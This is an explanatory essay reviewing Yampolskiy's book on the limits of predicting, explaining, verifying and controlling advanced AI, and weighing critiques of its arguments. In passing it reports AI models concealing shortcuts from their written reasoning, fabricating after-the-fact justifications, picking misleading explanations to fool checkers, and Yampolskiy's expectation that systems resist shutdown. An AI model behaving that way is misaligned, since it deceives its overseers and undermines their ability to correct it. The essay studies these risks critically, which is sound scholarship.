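# Roman Yampolskiy's AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable (2024)

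## The book, its source papers and its reception

In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully predict, explain, verify, own or control advanced AI, and that nobody can therefore guarantee that a superintelligence will be safe.

Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, where he founded the Cyber Security Lab. He has written about AI safety since at least 2011, when few academics did, and is often credited with coining the term.

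CRC Press published the 264-page book on 23 February 2024 in its Chapman & Hall/CRC series on artificial intelligence and robotics. According to the blurb, which Goodreads reproduces, the book is for both AI experts and enthusiasts, and general readers will find little technical jargon in it.

The book's strongest claims concern superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than any human in every domain that matters. Its argument also uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a human. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024, Yampolskiy said that existing systems were already smarter than the average person when averaged over common human tasks, so AGI had arrived by one definition.

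Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He settled on roughly that wording in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), after collecting several pages of other people's definitions. An aligned system could overrule people while still looking after them well, and a system under human control could do harm by carrying out a malicious order exactly as given. Writers often confuse alignment with control, according to the legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

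### Thirteen chapters and the papers behind them

The publisher's contents list has an introduction followed by five chapters on one limit each:

- **Unpredictability** (chapter 2): people cannot foresee exactly what a smarter system will do, even if they know its goals.
- **Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility** (3): some AI decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and within human grasp.
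- **Unverifiability** (4): nobody can check a proof, a program or an intelligent agent with complete certainty.
- **Unownability** (5): nobody can own advanced AI in the full legal sense.
- **Uncontrollability** (6): people cannot keep permanent and safe control of a superintelligence.

The rest of the book is more loosely connected. Chapter 9 covers legal personhood for AI, chapter 10 covers machine consciousness, and the other five chapters are closer to free-standing essays.

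Chapter 7, "Pathways to Danger", apparently reworks Yampolskiy's 2015 paper *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*. His premise is that anyone who has to handle a dangerous system needs to know how it became dangerous. He sorts the routes into eight categories by timing (before or after deployment) and cause (somebody's intent, a mistake, the environment, or the system's own development). A weapon that an army builds to kill falls into a different category from a harmless product that hackers later corrupt. The taxonomy doesn't settle who decides what counts as dangerous, and one Goodreads reader recalls an example from the book that shows how people might disagree. People in the West might call an AI malevolent for correctly enforcing Sharia law, while an Islamic state might say the same of an AI that enforced democracy.

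A 2019 paper, *Predicting Future AI Failures from Historic Examples*, was a forerunner of chapter 8, "Accidents". In it, Yampolskiy reviewed dozens of past failures and predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI grew more capable. He also proposed a "Fundamental Thesis of Security", that every security system eventually fails. His prediction about AI failures is a weak induction from a list of cases, since the number of failures would also rise if more people used more AI.

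Chapter 11, "Personal Universes", shares its title with another 2019 paper and contains the book's oddest constructive proposal. People disagree about values, so there is no single set of values to program into a machine. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy proposed giving every person a private simulated world, run however that person likes, with visits by invitation. Each world would then have to suit only one person, and nobody would need to reconcile the values of eight billion people. He grants that each simulation must still satisfy its occupant, and that someone has to secure the "substrate", the machinery on which all the worlds run. The second concession is a large one, because whatever runs the machinery has power over everyone inside, so the control problem recurs there.

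Chapter 12, "Human ≠ AGI", which shares its title with a 2020 paper by Yampolskiy, argues that humans are good at human things but are not general intelligences. His example in the Fridman interview is that he cannot learn to communicate as a dog does, though a truly general intelligence should be able to. On this view, AGI is a higher target than "human-level AI". This is in tension with his remark in the same interview that the models of 2024 might already qualify as AGI.

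The last chapter, "Skepticism", appears to draw on his 2021 paper *AI Risk Skepticism*. In that paper he classified the reasons people give for dismissing AI risk, compared them with other kinds of scientific scepticism, and suggested ways to make such doubts less common among AI researchers, which is slightly different from answering them.

The core chapters are older work too. Yampolskiy made the argument of chapter 2 in *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). *On Controllability of AI* quotes his definitions of unexplainability and incomprehensibility from an earlier paper. The web list *Impossibility theorems in AI* traces unverifiability to a 2017 paper of his. The chapters on ownership, personhood and consciousness seem to have forerunners in *Unownability of AI*, *Human Indignity* (2018) and *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents* (2017).

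Chapter 6 matches *On Controllability of AI* closely enough to compare them line by line. Courthouse News quoted three passages from the book in *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe*, and all three are in the paper. One, about the few years before AGI in which a single person might still influence the outcome, is identical. Another, on why less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones, differs by a comma and an abbreviation. In the third, the paper's "Either we prosper or we die" became "The outcome could be prosperity or extinction". None of the three adds a new step to the argument.

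The book's clearest additions are smoother English and the arrangement of scattered papers under one thesis, though it is still noticeable that the papers were written separately. A reader on Goodreads complained about typos, a chapter that seemed to come from another book, and a sole author who keeps writing "we". The reader was also sad that Yampolskiy had used AI to write the blurb and part of the introduction.

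### What "impossible" means here

An impossibility result is a proof that, under stated assumptions, no method can solve a given problem. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, count Alan Turing's work on undecidability among the best-known examples. Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop running. People can still prove that many particular programs stop.

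In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy writes that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code and control it fully. He also quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who values impossibility proofs because, if no method of type X can solve a problem, one should study the methods outside X. Lipton worries that the people who write such proofs are often careless about whether X really covers everything.

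"Impossible" has a much weaker meaning in ordinary speech than in mathematics. Yampolskiy takes this distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, who noticed that the word can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from specified axioms or "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky admitted that he had only ever used it in the second sense. He also warned against declaring safe AI impossible in theory, because such a claim covers every mind that anyone could ever design, and one counterexample would disprove it. Yampolskiy quotes the warning with approval and then says that he is seeking the mathematical kind of impossibility.

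How far did he get? He has partly graded himself. The survey with Mario Brcic, a computer scientist at the University of Zagreb, contains a long table of impossibility results with a column for whether each one has a proof. For the limits in the book, the marks are these:

| Limit | Proved, according to Brcic and Yampolskiy? | Their qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiability | Yes | None |
| Unpredictability of superhuman AI | Yes, but not rigorously | The definition of "superhuman" is in question |
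| Uncontrollability of AI | Yes, but not rigorously | Under degenerate conditions |
| Unexplainability | No | Treats an explanation as a proof |
| Incomprehensibility | No | Treats an explanation as a proof; a separate theorem, with its own definition of comprehension, gets a yes |

The table does not include unownability. Yampolskiy also did not give an unqualified yes to any of the three adjectives in the book's title, as applied to AI smarter than people, three years before he chose that title.

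### Press, endorsements and reviews

The publisher opened its press release, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, with the warning that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. This is a claim about the burden of proof, and it would stand even if every impossibility argument in the book failed. It is also broader than the book's main thesis, since it covers AI in general. Further down, the release has Yampolskiy in a milder mood, asking for more safety research and for people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans. (He has since hardened. In September 2026 he told The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast, that superintelligence needs a permanent ban.)

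Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Controlled?* reprinted the publisher's press release nearly in full, SciTechDaily also ran it, and Newsweek based a story on its quotations. The Independent's *There is no evidence that AI can be controlled, expert says* covered the same claims. Much of the early coverage therefore repeated the publisher's account of the book.

Courthouse News asked Yampolskiy by email how exactly AI would turn catastrophic. He replied that catastrophe was not guaranteed "but very likely", because most non-human agents would not share human values by default. That is a judgement about what kinds of agents people are likely to build, and it does not follow from any theorem in the book's list of limits.

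The publisher's page carries three endorsements of the book. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark calls it captivating; James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, calls it a must-read; and the philosopher Marcus Arvan praises it for cataloguing wide bodies of research. These endorsements are promotional, not independent reviews. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which Yampolskiy thanks in the 2020 paper for funding part of his work.

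Signed reviews are scarce, and no academic journal or major magazine seems to have published one. This is a pity because Yampolskiy claims to offer proofs, and specialists are the people who could check them. The Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies held a seminar on the book in May 2025, where Yampolskiy presented its main ideas. The center's notice (2026) lists nine discussants but doesn't include any objections they raised.

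On Goodreads, 36 of 47 readers gave the book four or five stars. Seven wrote reviews, though none tested the book's proofs. They liked its breadth and its references, which by one reader's estimate fill half the pages. A self-described sceptic called it a must-read. One admirer found the prose hard going and called reading the book "a chore that everyone should do". Another reader complained that it offers no definitive long-term answers and doesn't explain why politicians and the wealthy are in such a hurry.

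### The 99.9% estimate

The number most people associate with Yampolskiy comes from his publicity for the book. Business Insider reported in June 2024 that he had told Lex Fridman there was a 99.9% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a hundred years. In the opening of the interview, though, both figures come from Fridman, who introduced Yampolskiy as someone who puts the risk at "99.99 and many more nines percent" and supplied the hundred-year horizon when Yampolskiy asked him what timeframe he had in mind.

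Yampolskiy replied that controlling superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual motion machine, because people would have to write the most complex software ever on the first try, with zero bugs, and keep it that way for a century or more. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the interview down into premises, lists the equivalence between permanent safety and bug-free software as one of them. The near-certainty depends on this premise and would not be justified if people could survive some of the bugs.

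Other estimates are far lower. Fridman said most of the engineers he talks to estimate 1% to 20%, and Business Insider compared Yampolskiy's figure with a survey of 2,700 AI researchers that put the chance of extinction at 5%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, and over 10% within the next decade from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

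Part of the gap between Yampolskiy's and Hubinger's estimates comes from their different time horizons. At a constant rate of risk, Yampolskiy's 99.9% over a century is about 50% per decade, while Hubinger's 10% over a decade would come to about 65% over a century. The two estimates are therefore closer than they first appear, though Yampolskiy's implied risk per decade is still about five times as high.

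The passages that Courthouse News quotes from the book give no probability of extinction. The closest they come is the phrase "an almost guaranteed event". In the 2020 paper, that event is the arrival of misaligned AI without an effective safety programme, which Yampolskiy wrote had the "potential" to cause an existential catastrophe. In the press release, the almost guaranteed event is the development of superintelligence itself. Neither version gives a 99.9% probability of extinction.

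## Unpredictability, unexplainability and unverifiability

Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments, several of which he set out in papers between 2016 and 2019, do not depend on any estimate of how likely extinction is. The definitions of unpredictability, unexplainability and unverifiability are easy to confuse, but the example of an amateur who always loses to her chess engine is enough to distinguish them.

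| Limit | What nobody can do, according to Yampolskiy's papers | The amateur's version |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Precisely and consistently predict a smarter system's actions, even knowing its final goals | She knows that the engine is after checkmate but cannot name its next move |
| Unexplainability | Give an explanation of certain decisions that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible | The engine's short reason for giving up its queen leaves things out, and its full reason runs to millions of positions |
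| Incomprehensibility | Completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions | She gets the full printout and cannot take it in |
| Unverifiability | Check a proof, a program or an intelligent agent with complete certainty | She cannot be sure that no hidden bug will ever make the engine play an illegal move |

A system can be subject to one limit but not another. If the engine played its openings from a fixed list, the amateur could predict those moves perfectly without knowing why they were good. If somebody proved that the engine never plays an illegal move, she still could not predict which legal move it would play.

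### Predicting a smarter player

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The step from predicting decisions to being equally smart is doubtful. If the engine is deterministic, the amateur can install a second copy on her laptop with the same settings, and read off each move before her opponent plays it. She would predict every move without getting any better at chess. Yampolskiy could reply that she is borrowing the engine's intelligence, which is fair, but then the proof covers only people without tools. Developers who test an AI system usually have a copy of it. (Running the copy may itself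 be risky, if the system can do harm during the test.)

Even if the proof works, it shows only that nobody can predict every decision. The paper acknowledges that people can do better than chance with statistics. They can often predict outcomes too, as the amateur does when she expects to lose. Yampolskiy makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Its developers did not know which moves it would choose, but they could predict that it would try to win.

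Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability as "Bayesian surprise", meaning how far an observation shifts the observer's beliefs. He suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the observer and the AI. That may be true of a chess engine's moves, but its victories become less surprising as it gets stronger.

The paper also quotes people who think that much about a superintelligence is predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects it to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thinks that people who knew its values could work out roughly what kind of world it would build. The physicist Michael Nielsen would start making predictions from what the laws of physics rule out. Yampolskiy ends with his own prediction that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, meaning goals useful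 for almost any purpose.

People can also put bounds on behaviour they can't predict. A chess engine's next move is unknown, but it will be one of perhaps thirty legal ones. This works because people know the rules completely. Yampolskiy borrows the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for the opposite case, in which an agent uses facts people don't know to form strategies they wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. The paper gives human psychology as its example of a domain with many unknown pathways, so the argument is much more worrying for a system that talks to people all day than for one that plays a board game.

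Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes 100% safe AI impossible, but that safer AI is still worth pursuing. The argument assumes that safety requires predicting every action, yet a chess engine is harmless even though nobody can predict its moves. Brcic and Yampolskiy later raised the open question of how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough for safety.

### Explanations and finite minds

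*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) starts from a trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility. Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. The bank could give a rejected applicant all hundred facts and the network's weights, the numbers that set how much each fact counts, but this explanation would be useless despite being accurate. It could instead name the two facts that counted most. The applicant would understand this, but the other 98 facts also contributed, and the network might have decided differently without them.

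To turn this familiar difficulty into a proof, Yampolskiy treats an explanation as a compressed copy of the decision process, shorter than the original but with nothing relevant missing. He then applies the pigeonhole principle, by which eight pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only seven. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (four with two digits, two with one, and the empty string), so no method can shorten all eight and still tell them apart. The same is true at every length, so some decisions would have no shorter explanation without loss.

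Strings that resist compression look random, but a chess engine that wins by exploiting patterns does not choose its moves at random, so it is unclear which decisions the argument from incompressibility covers. Yampolskiy's own example of a good explanation is that a chess engine sacrificed its queen because doing so forces checkmate in 12 moves. He rejects limiting an AI to decisions it can explain because it would sometimes have to pass over the best one. This objection concerns performance, and while a chess engine limited this way would win fewer games, a bank might gladly accept the equivalent loss on its mortgages.

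There is also a pigeonhole argument for incomprehensibility. A human mind has a finite number of states and some possible minds have vastly more, so a human mind could never fully understand them. This argument assumes that understanding something requires a separate mental state for each of its states. But an odometer with enough digits has more possible readings than a brain has states, and a child can understand it by learning the rule for how the digits advance.

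Yampolskiy also suggests that humans cannot understand concepts that would require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. He contrasts the roughly seven items a human can hold in short-term memory with a trillion for a machine. Both comparisons involve one person without pen and paper, but mathematicians regularly handle proofs that none of them could hold in mind at once.

Yampolskiy's most ambitious argument maps decisions onto mathematical conjectures and explanations onto proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that in any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof, so under this mapping some decisions would have no explanation. Yampolskiy concedes that the mapping need not preserve meaning. I think this defeats the argument, because an unprovable statement about numbers then doesn't imply that any real decision, such as whether to approve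 a mortgage, lacks an explanation.

 

Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that any decision a computer has actually made has at least one fully accurate explanation, which is the complete record of the computation. However, that record may be impossible for anyone to understand.

Safety does not always require anybody to. A regulator who suspects the bank of racial bias can change the applicant's race on the form, run the network again and see whether the answer changes. (This would miss a network that inferred race from the postcode, so the regulator would need further tests, but still not a complete explanation.)

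Yampolskiy's argument is stronger on accidents and deception. Engineers need an accurate account of an accident to prevent another. People who are used to accepting answers without reasons may not notice when a system starts to manipulate them, and a capable system could tailor its lies to the listener. Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a proof of a related result, which they call the unfairness of explainability. Anything shorter than the full record leaves several explanations that fit the decision equally well. A dishonest system can pick one that makes a harmful decision look kind, and it can do this better the more it knows about whoever is checking.

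Researchers can now measure part of this problem because many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports how often models made up a justification after the fact. The rates ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode on, and no model was entirely faithful. This roughly 300-fold difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on how developers build and train a model.

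Training can also make stated reasoning less accurate. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. The failure had a known cause that developers can avoid, and it does not show that accurate explanations are impossible.

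### Checking the checkers

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) defines a verifier as an agent that checks a proof step by step, from the axioms to the conclusion. A verifier may be a mathematician, the mathematical community or a computer program, and any of these can make mistakes. Each verifier therefore needs another to check it, and eventually none is left to do the checking. A verifier can't settle the matter by checking itself, because a bug could make it wrongly report that it is correct. Extra checks raise confidence but never bring it to 100%.

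If a proof has 10,000 steps, and each step independently has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that the checker misses, then the proof has about a 1% chance of containing an undetected error (1 − 0.999999^10,000). A second checker that catches 99% of the errors the first one missed would reduce that chance to 0.01%, and a third of the same quality would reduce it to one in a million. These figures hold only if the checkers fail independently, since a second copy of a faulty program would miss the same errors.

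Machine-checked proofs have made these checks much stronger. In 2026 AI systems produced proofs of new mathematical results that a computer could check in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. Lean applies the same rules to every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof.

People still have to trust the checker and the hardware it runs on. They also have to trust the specification, the formal statement of what the proof establishes, because a perfect proof of the wrong statement is no help. Yampolskiy quotes a warning that the computer scientist Donald Knuth attached to some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

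For AI safety, the specification is the harder of the two. The rules of chess fill a few pages, so an engineer could state precisely that an engine never plays an illegal move, and then try to prove it. Nobody has an equally precise statement of "never harms anyone". Yampolskiy cites Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who warn in their work on verified AI that engineers may be unable even to list the features of the environment that matter.

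This is a better argument than the regress. The regress applies to everything, even the tic-tac-toe program that Yampolskiy considers fully controllable, so it cannot by itself show that superintelligence is unsafe. His 2016 paper ends with the hope that probabilistic checking can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", which reasonably describes how engineers already work.

### Rice's theorem and containment

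Rice's theorem would limit even a checker with no bugs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't.

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, applied this kind of reasoning to harm. Their proof, which Yampolskiy reproduces, goes roughly as follows:

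1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm can always tell whether running a given program on given data will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first simulates T on I, harmlessly, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. Harm would therefore reveal whether T stops, for every T and every I. Turing's result rules this out, so Harm cannot exist.

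They argue that containing a superintelligence requires knowing in advance whether what it runs will be harmful, and conclude that no procedure can solve the containment problem either.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a rebuttal that February, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepted the theorem but pointed out that engineers study particular programs and do not need to judge arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, for example, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection and assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as subroutines. CSER answered that engineers could build it not to. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing what to work out.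 CSER conceded that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are very hard to predict in practice.

Rice's theorem also allows for a cautious checker, which approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety and rejects all others, including some safe ones. The theorem rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program.

The physicist Matthew Fox questions whether Rice's theorem covers the relevant properties. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), he built a formal theory of machine traits, such as being contained or moral, and found that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has one. Deciding such questions is therefore not necessarily impossible, even for arbitrary machines, but Fox does not supply a method.

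*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for building an infinite family of systems that all provably have a desired property. The method starts with a finite set of components that provably have the property and combines them only by operations that provably preserve it. Ordinary neural networks, for example, perform a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so they always stop, and adding more layers does not change that. One could then in principle test such a network on every possible input, but an input of just 300 bits has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

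Their more practical suggestion is a filter in which a "judge" function inspects each output and replaces anything unacceptable with a safe default. The amateur's engine could have a filter that checks each move against the rules and resigns if the move is illegal. With a correct filter, the engine would never play an illegal move, however unpredictable or inexplicable its internal workings were.

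Melo and colleagues admit that the hard part is writing a judge function that captures human values. They also warn that putting a model in a loop, as developers do when they build an agent, can break the guarantee unless something forces the loop to end. The journal version is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but the construction only makes it decidable whether a system satisfies a given judge.

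### The 9% estimate

Yampolskiy accepts the distinction between arbitrary and particular programs in theory. He quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on controlling a superintelligent machine that somebody hands over: "If that were the task, we would be toast." Russell thinks designers have an easier task because they can choose what to build. Yampolskiy replies that the first AGI will probably not come from people who design for safety.

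Yampolskiy supports this with conference attendance figures. A top machine-learning conference attracts about 10,000 people, and its safety workshop perhaps 100, or 1%. If each safety researcher is, generously, ten times as productive as anyone else, the 100 count as 1,000 against 9,900 others, or about 9% of the total. He concludes that there is about a 91% chance of having to deal with "an arbitrary AI".

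The result depends heavily on the inputs. With 1,000 safety researchers instead of 100, the same calculation gives 53%. Workshop attendance is also a poor measure of who cares about safety. Nor does headcount reliably predict who will build AGI first, since a few companies have most of the necessary computing power. Those companies do some safety work. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards in training and use, monitoring after launch, and independent external testing.

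A deeper problem is that "arbitrary" changes meaning. In Rice's theorem it means any program, including one built to defeat the checker, but in Yampolskiy's estimate it means a program whose designers did not put safety first. Rice's theorem does not rule out proving things about a particular program of that kind.

A practical worry remains. CSER had in mind software that engineers write so that they can reason about it, such as a verified operating system. Developers of today's leading models instead train them on huge amounts of data and then study the result, which is close to the situation Russell hoped to avoid.

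## The argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled

People control many things they cannot fully predict or explain, such as horses, so uncontrollability needs a separate argument. The fullest version of that argument is in *On Controllability of AI*, the 2020 paper that chapter 6 of the book closely follows.

Yampolskiy analyses what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. A method that could control such a system should also work on anything simpler, just as cryptographers reason that a cipher that withstands the strongest attacker will also withstand weaker ones. However, even if nobody can control a system that rewrites itself, people might still control one whose code its developers have frozen. The paper leaves the easier cases to future work, but Yampolskiy expects that people will eventually have to face the hardest one as technology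 advances, and thinks they will get only one attempt.

### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road |
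| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at the gym because the passenger could use a workout |

He also considers merging people with AI, so that the controller and the controlled are the same entity. He expects the human brain to become the bottleneck in the merged system and eventually to play no part in it.

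His argument then has four premises:

1. Explicit control fails because some orders are impossible to obey.
2. Delegated control puts the AI in charge, and the AI would not serve people as they are now.
3. Implicit and aligned control trade safety against control and guarantee neither.
4. Where extinction is possible, anything less than a guarantee is not safe enough.

If all four are true, nobody can safely control a superintelligence.

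### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy imagines giving an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. He models this on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Gödel's incompleteness proof. He distinguishes it from an order to draw a four-sided triangle, which can't be carried out but doesn't turn obedience into disobedience.

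A soldier who received the same order would be just as stuck. The paradox shows that no agent can satisfy every order, whether or not it is superintelligent. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept in their survey that the result covers any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even a person's attempts at self-control. They call this counter-intuitive and ask for a better definition of explicit control. A car that ignored contradictory orders, or asked the passenger what she meant, would be no less controllable in practice.

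The example of the car on the highway is a better objection to explicit control. People give ambiguous, foolish and sometimes malicious orders, and a powerful system that followed them literally would be dangerous. That is a good reason to want an AI with some common sense, which Yampolskiy calls implicit control.

### Advice from a future humanity

Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by criticizing Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wished to be. He objects that the AI would serve these extrapolated humans (H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀), whose values present-day humans (H₀) might reject. The AI would then have to force those values on living people or alter the people until they agreed. He adds that the extrapolated humans might decide that nobody should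 have children, which would lead to extinction.

Much of this depends on how far the AI extrapolates people's values. Values change over a lifetime, and few would say that this turns people into somebody else. An AI could extrapolate a short way, explain what it had found and wait for people to agree, although that would no longer be delegated control in Yampolskiy's sense.

He also argues more generally that a superintelligent adviser must have values different from ours, because one with the same values would not be very useful. This confuses values with knowledge. A doctor and her patient both want the patient to recover, and the doctor is useful because she knows which drug works. An AI could in principle share people's values and know far more about how to act on them.

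Yampolskiy could reply that shared values would still not put people in charge. His example is babies, who get much more capable adults to look after them and are better off for it, but do not make the decisions. This is a fair point about control, but it makes the second premise nearly true by definition, since an AI that makes all the decisions is not under human control. It also leaves open whether life under such an AI would be safe.

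### The types in between

Most developers would presumably want something like implicit or aligned control, so the argument depends most on the third premise. Yampolskiy spends about a paragraph on it. He describes both types of control as falling between the two extremes, and concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both."

When von Wendt and Ellen posted a summary of the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, a commenter objected to this step. The commenter wrote that the paper addresses two extreme examples and dismisses everything in between without supporting the claim that nothing there can work. The commenter agreed that controlling superintelligence poses severe problems, but wanted claims no stronger than the support for them.

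The objection is correct, as the car example shows. A passenger who needs a toilet and gets a rest stop has lost neither safety nor control. The two conflict only when she wants something dangerous, such as driving at 150 miles an hour, and the car must either comply or refuse. Yampolskiy's best example of such a conflict involves malicious users. If an AI refuses their orders, people lose some control over it, and if it obeys, they lose safety. But giving up a little control can be worthwhile. Airbus pilots still fly the aircraft even though its software normally overrides them when they are about to stall it.

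In the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy said he would show, for all four types of control, that nobody can have both safety and control with 100% certainty. Brcic and Yampolskiy later wrote that the status of implicit, aligned and delegated control needs more research, so by Yampolskiy's own account three of the four cases are still open.

He also makes a large concession in the paper itself. He expects human control to fall as AI becomes more capable and autonomous, but he thinks people could give up some capability for some control and settle at an equilibrium where a system could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk. In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version of the paper, he calls this equilibrium our best chance of protecting the species. In the abstract of the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that advanced AI cannot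 be "fully controlled", which is a much weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that a controlled superintelligence is impossible by definition.

### Does a controller need a complete model?

Linda Linsefors, who sent feedback on the LessWrong summary, thought the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. In that survey, Yampolskiy argues that a solution to the control problem would mean several established theorems were wrong. That follows only if control requires what those theorems rule out. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no voting system can turn everyone's rankings into a group ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions, but countries still hold elections using systems that don't meet them all.

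The Good Regulator theorem, by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, is the result closest to the subject. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired state, as a thermostat does for a room. The usual summary of the theorem is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy reasons that people cannot model a superintelligence and therefore cannot regulate one.

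The theorem does not show that people need a full model of a superintelligence's mind to keep its behaviour within bounds. A thermostat represents a whole house by one temperature, with no information about draughts or open windows. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem concerns optimal regulators, and that a sufficiently good regulator need not be optimal. Even the simplest optimal regulator only has to match a simplified image of the system, in which many different states may count as one.

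Ashby's law of requisite variety is more worrying. Roughly, a regulator needs enough responses to deal with the variety of disturbances it will meet. A car with brakes but no steering wheel cannot avoid a hazard it has to drive around. A superintelligence could presumably create problems for which people had no response ready. But one response can handle many problems, and switching the system off would handle most of them if people could still do it. Yampolskiy expects advanced systems to resist being switched off, because a system that is off cannot achieve its goals. His survey with Brcic lists the impossibility of switching an AI off as unproved except under limited assumptions.

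Yampolskiy describes another difficulty as a Catch-22. If the controller of a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as the system it controls, people would need one controlled superintelligence before they could build another. He quotes a reply from Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who note that designers choose the system's goals, and that greater intelligence is no threat in a system that only tries to help. Their reply would resolve the Catch-22 only if developers can reliably give a system the goals they choose.

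### From "no guarantee" to "not safe enough"

Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can be 100% certain of controlling a superintelligence, nobody can be 100% certain that a bridge will hold either, and people still cross bridges. His fourth premise is meant to explain why AI is different. He writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where existential risk is concerned.

His fullest defence of this comes from the Lex Fridman interview, where he compared lasting control to a perpetual motion machine and to software that never has a bug. *Why They Disagree*, which used language models to reconstruct the arguments of podcast guests, finds three more premises in this "perpetual safety machine" argument:

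- AI systems will keep learning, will eventually modify themselves, and will meet malicious people.
- A self-modifying system could store parts of its code outside itself, so guarantees about it would not last.
- Nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

The perpetual motion machine is only an analogy. Such a machine would violate the conservation of energy, but no comparable law implies that every safeguard must fail.

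If the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100), and over a long enough period it approaches certainty. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds about 2%, even though no single year is free of risk. Permanent safety therefore does not require zero risk, but it does require the risk to fall quickly enough, and the rest of the argument depends on the risk not doing so.

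According to *Why They Disagree*, Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and thinks that many good AI systems could make failures recoverable. Yampolskiy rejects both claims. Their positions are forecasts, and no impossibility theorem settles them.

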